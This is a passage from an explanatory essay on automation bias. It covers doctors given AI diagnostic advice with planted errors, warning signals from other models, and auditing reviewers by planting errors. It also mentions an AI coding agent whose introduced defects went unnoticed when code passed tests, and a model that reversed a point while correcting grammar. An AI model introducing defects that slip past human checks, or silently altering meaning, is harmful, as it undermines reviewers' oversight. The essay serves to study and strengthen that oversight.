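This is one of the few remedies researchers have tested on the revision of prose. But Lou and colleagues planted no errors and didn't measure slant, and the students may have cared less about someone else's essay than they would about their own. Comments can be slanted too. If every comment on the manager's memo suggested another advantage of remote days, she could make 15 separate decisions and end up with the same one-sided memo, though she would see each change. A reversal like the one in Claude Haiku's grammar correction would have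 stood out if it had been presented as a comment.

### What a trial of trained doctors can show

Employers often respond to the risks of AI by training their staff. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) examined how much protection training offers. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the model's advice unchanged. For the others, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

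Doctors given unchanged advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That difference is an average over six cases, only three of which had errors in the advice. If the flawed advice did not lower scores in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. In this trial, 20 hours of training therefore did not fully protect doctors from the effects of flawed advice.

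The trial can't show that the training was useless, because all 44 doctors had taken the course. They lost 14 points after flawed advice. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points after the same advice, the course prevented almost half of the damage, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. The trial would have produced the same figures either way. To find out what the course achieves, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it or not, and then give both groups flawed advice.

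As in the mammogram experiment, no group worked without the AI, so the 14 points also include the loss of good help.

The same team then tested an addition to the training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors who had received the training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light showing the average rating that three other language models gave its advice. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

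The lights probably helped because they showed doctors where to look, which general warnings about biased suggestions don't do. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so it can't show which mattered more. The method also depends on other models detecting the error. That may be fairly easy when a researcher has inserted the error on purpose, but harder with natural mistakes, because models often make the same ones, as Shi and colleagues found for Sonnet and Gemini. If all four models rate 41% as plausible, the manager will see a green light.

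### Auditing the reviewers

An organisation that keeps every raw draft with its final text can find patterns that no individual editor can see. If 180 of 200 drafts on working conditions recommend more remote work, and 170 of the final texts do too, the organisation has found a tendency worth discussing. It still wouldn't know whether the drafts had influenced its managers or the managers already agreed with them. To find out, it could randomly assign managers drafts with opposite recommendations and calculate the share of final texts that keep their draft's recommendation.

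The amount of editing in such an archive is a poor measure of care, because a good draft needs few changes and frequent editing can leave many errors in place, as it did in the children's emergency department. The students in the experiment by Lou and colleagues changed three times as much text with the chatbot as they did with comments, but reported less mental effort with the chatbot.

Reviewers' own checks can mislead them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. People readily noticed a problem when the defect made a test fail, but when the code passed the available tests, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Many did check the code, but their checks were too general to reveal that defect. Similarly, running a spelling checker over a memo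 won't reveal a wrong survey figure.

To measure a catch rate, an auditor has to know which errors the drafts contained. Finding them afterwards means checking every statement. It is cheaper to plant some errors before the reviewers see the drafts, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation. Suppose that a company plants 100 errors and its reviewers correct 30 of them, a catch rate of 30%. In the same drafts they correct 12 real errors. The company can then estimate how many real errors there were:

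real errors ≈ real errors corrected ÷ catch rate for planted errors = 12 ÷ 0.30 = 40

About 28 real errors would therefore remain. With 100 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%, so between 18 and 43 real errors could remain. With only 20 planted errors, the range would be 15% to 52%, too wide to tell a fairly good reviewer from a poor one. Small companies would have to pool results from many reviewers, which is also fairer if the aim is to test the process.

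The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Doctors seem to catch invented details far more often than wrongly expanded abbreviations, so a hospital that planted only invented details would greatly overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. It should plant each kind of error, including omissions, and report the rates separately. Omissions are easy to create by deleting a sentence.

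Before the document goes out, someone must also remove any planted errors that the reviewer missed. Staff should know that these tests happen, though not when, or they will reasonably feel that their employer is trying to trap them. Planted errors measure the problem but don't necessarily reduce it. They might help a little, since one person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that an article invented by an AI "snapped me out of it" and prompted more careful checking, but it is unclear how long this effect lasts.

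### The memo again

The procedure below combines the remedies that suit a one-page memo. Nobody has tested the full procedure, and the times are guesses, apart from the four minutes per check assumed earlier.

| What the manager does | Minutes | Direct evidence from work on texts |
|---|---|---|
| Writes down her view, the points the memo must cover and a guess at any important figure | 10 | Yes, from essays and lists of ideas, but with mixed results |
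| Asks for a memo in neutral words, without her notes, and then for the strongest case against remote days | 5 | Little; the clearest evidence on hiding her view comes from diagnoses |
| Compares both drafts with her notes and lists what is missing | 5 | None |
| Thinks of a reason why each main claim might be wrong, then looks up the five that matter most | 25 | None for the reasons, which researchers tested on numerical estimates |
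| Writes the recommendation herself and asks for comments on it | 15 | Yes, for smaller and more deliberate changes, but not for catching errors |
| Marks the memo "Early Draft" and asks the director for objections | 1 | Yes, from colleagues reviewing a polished proposal |

This takes about an hour, compared with 90 minutes to write the memo without AI. If the director wants the memo in ten minutes, the manager should skip the notes, since people in Zhi and colleagues' experiment did worst when they had little time and got access to the chatbot late. She should spend four of those minutes on the survey.

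If she had the full hour, her notes would probably mention the trainees, because she deals with them every week, and she would notice that the first draft gives them half a sentence. If she looked up the survey, she would find that the figure is 14%, not 41%. Resignations would then be a weak opening for the memo, and she might recommend keeping the three remote days but having new staff spend their first months in the office.
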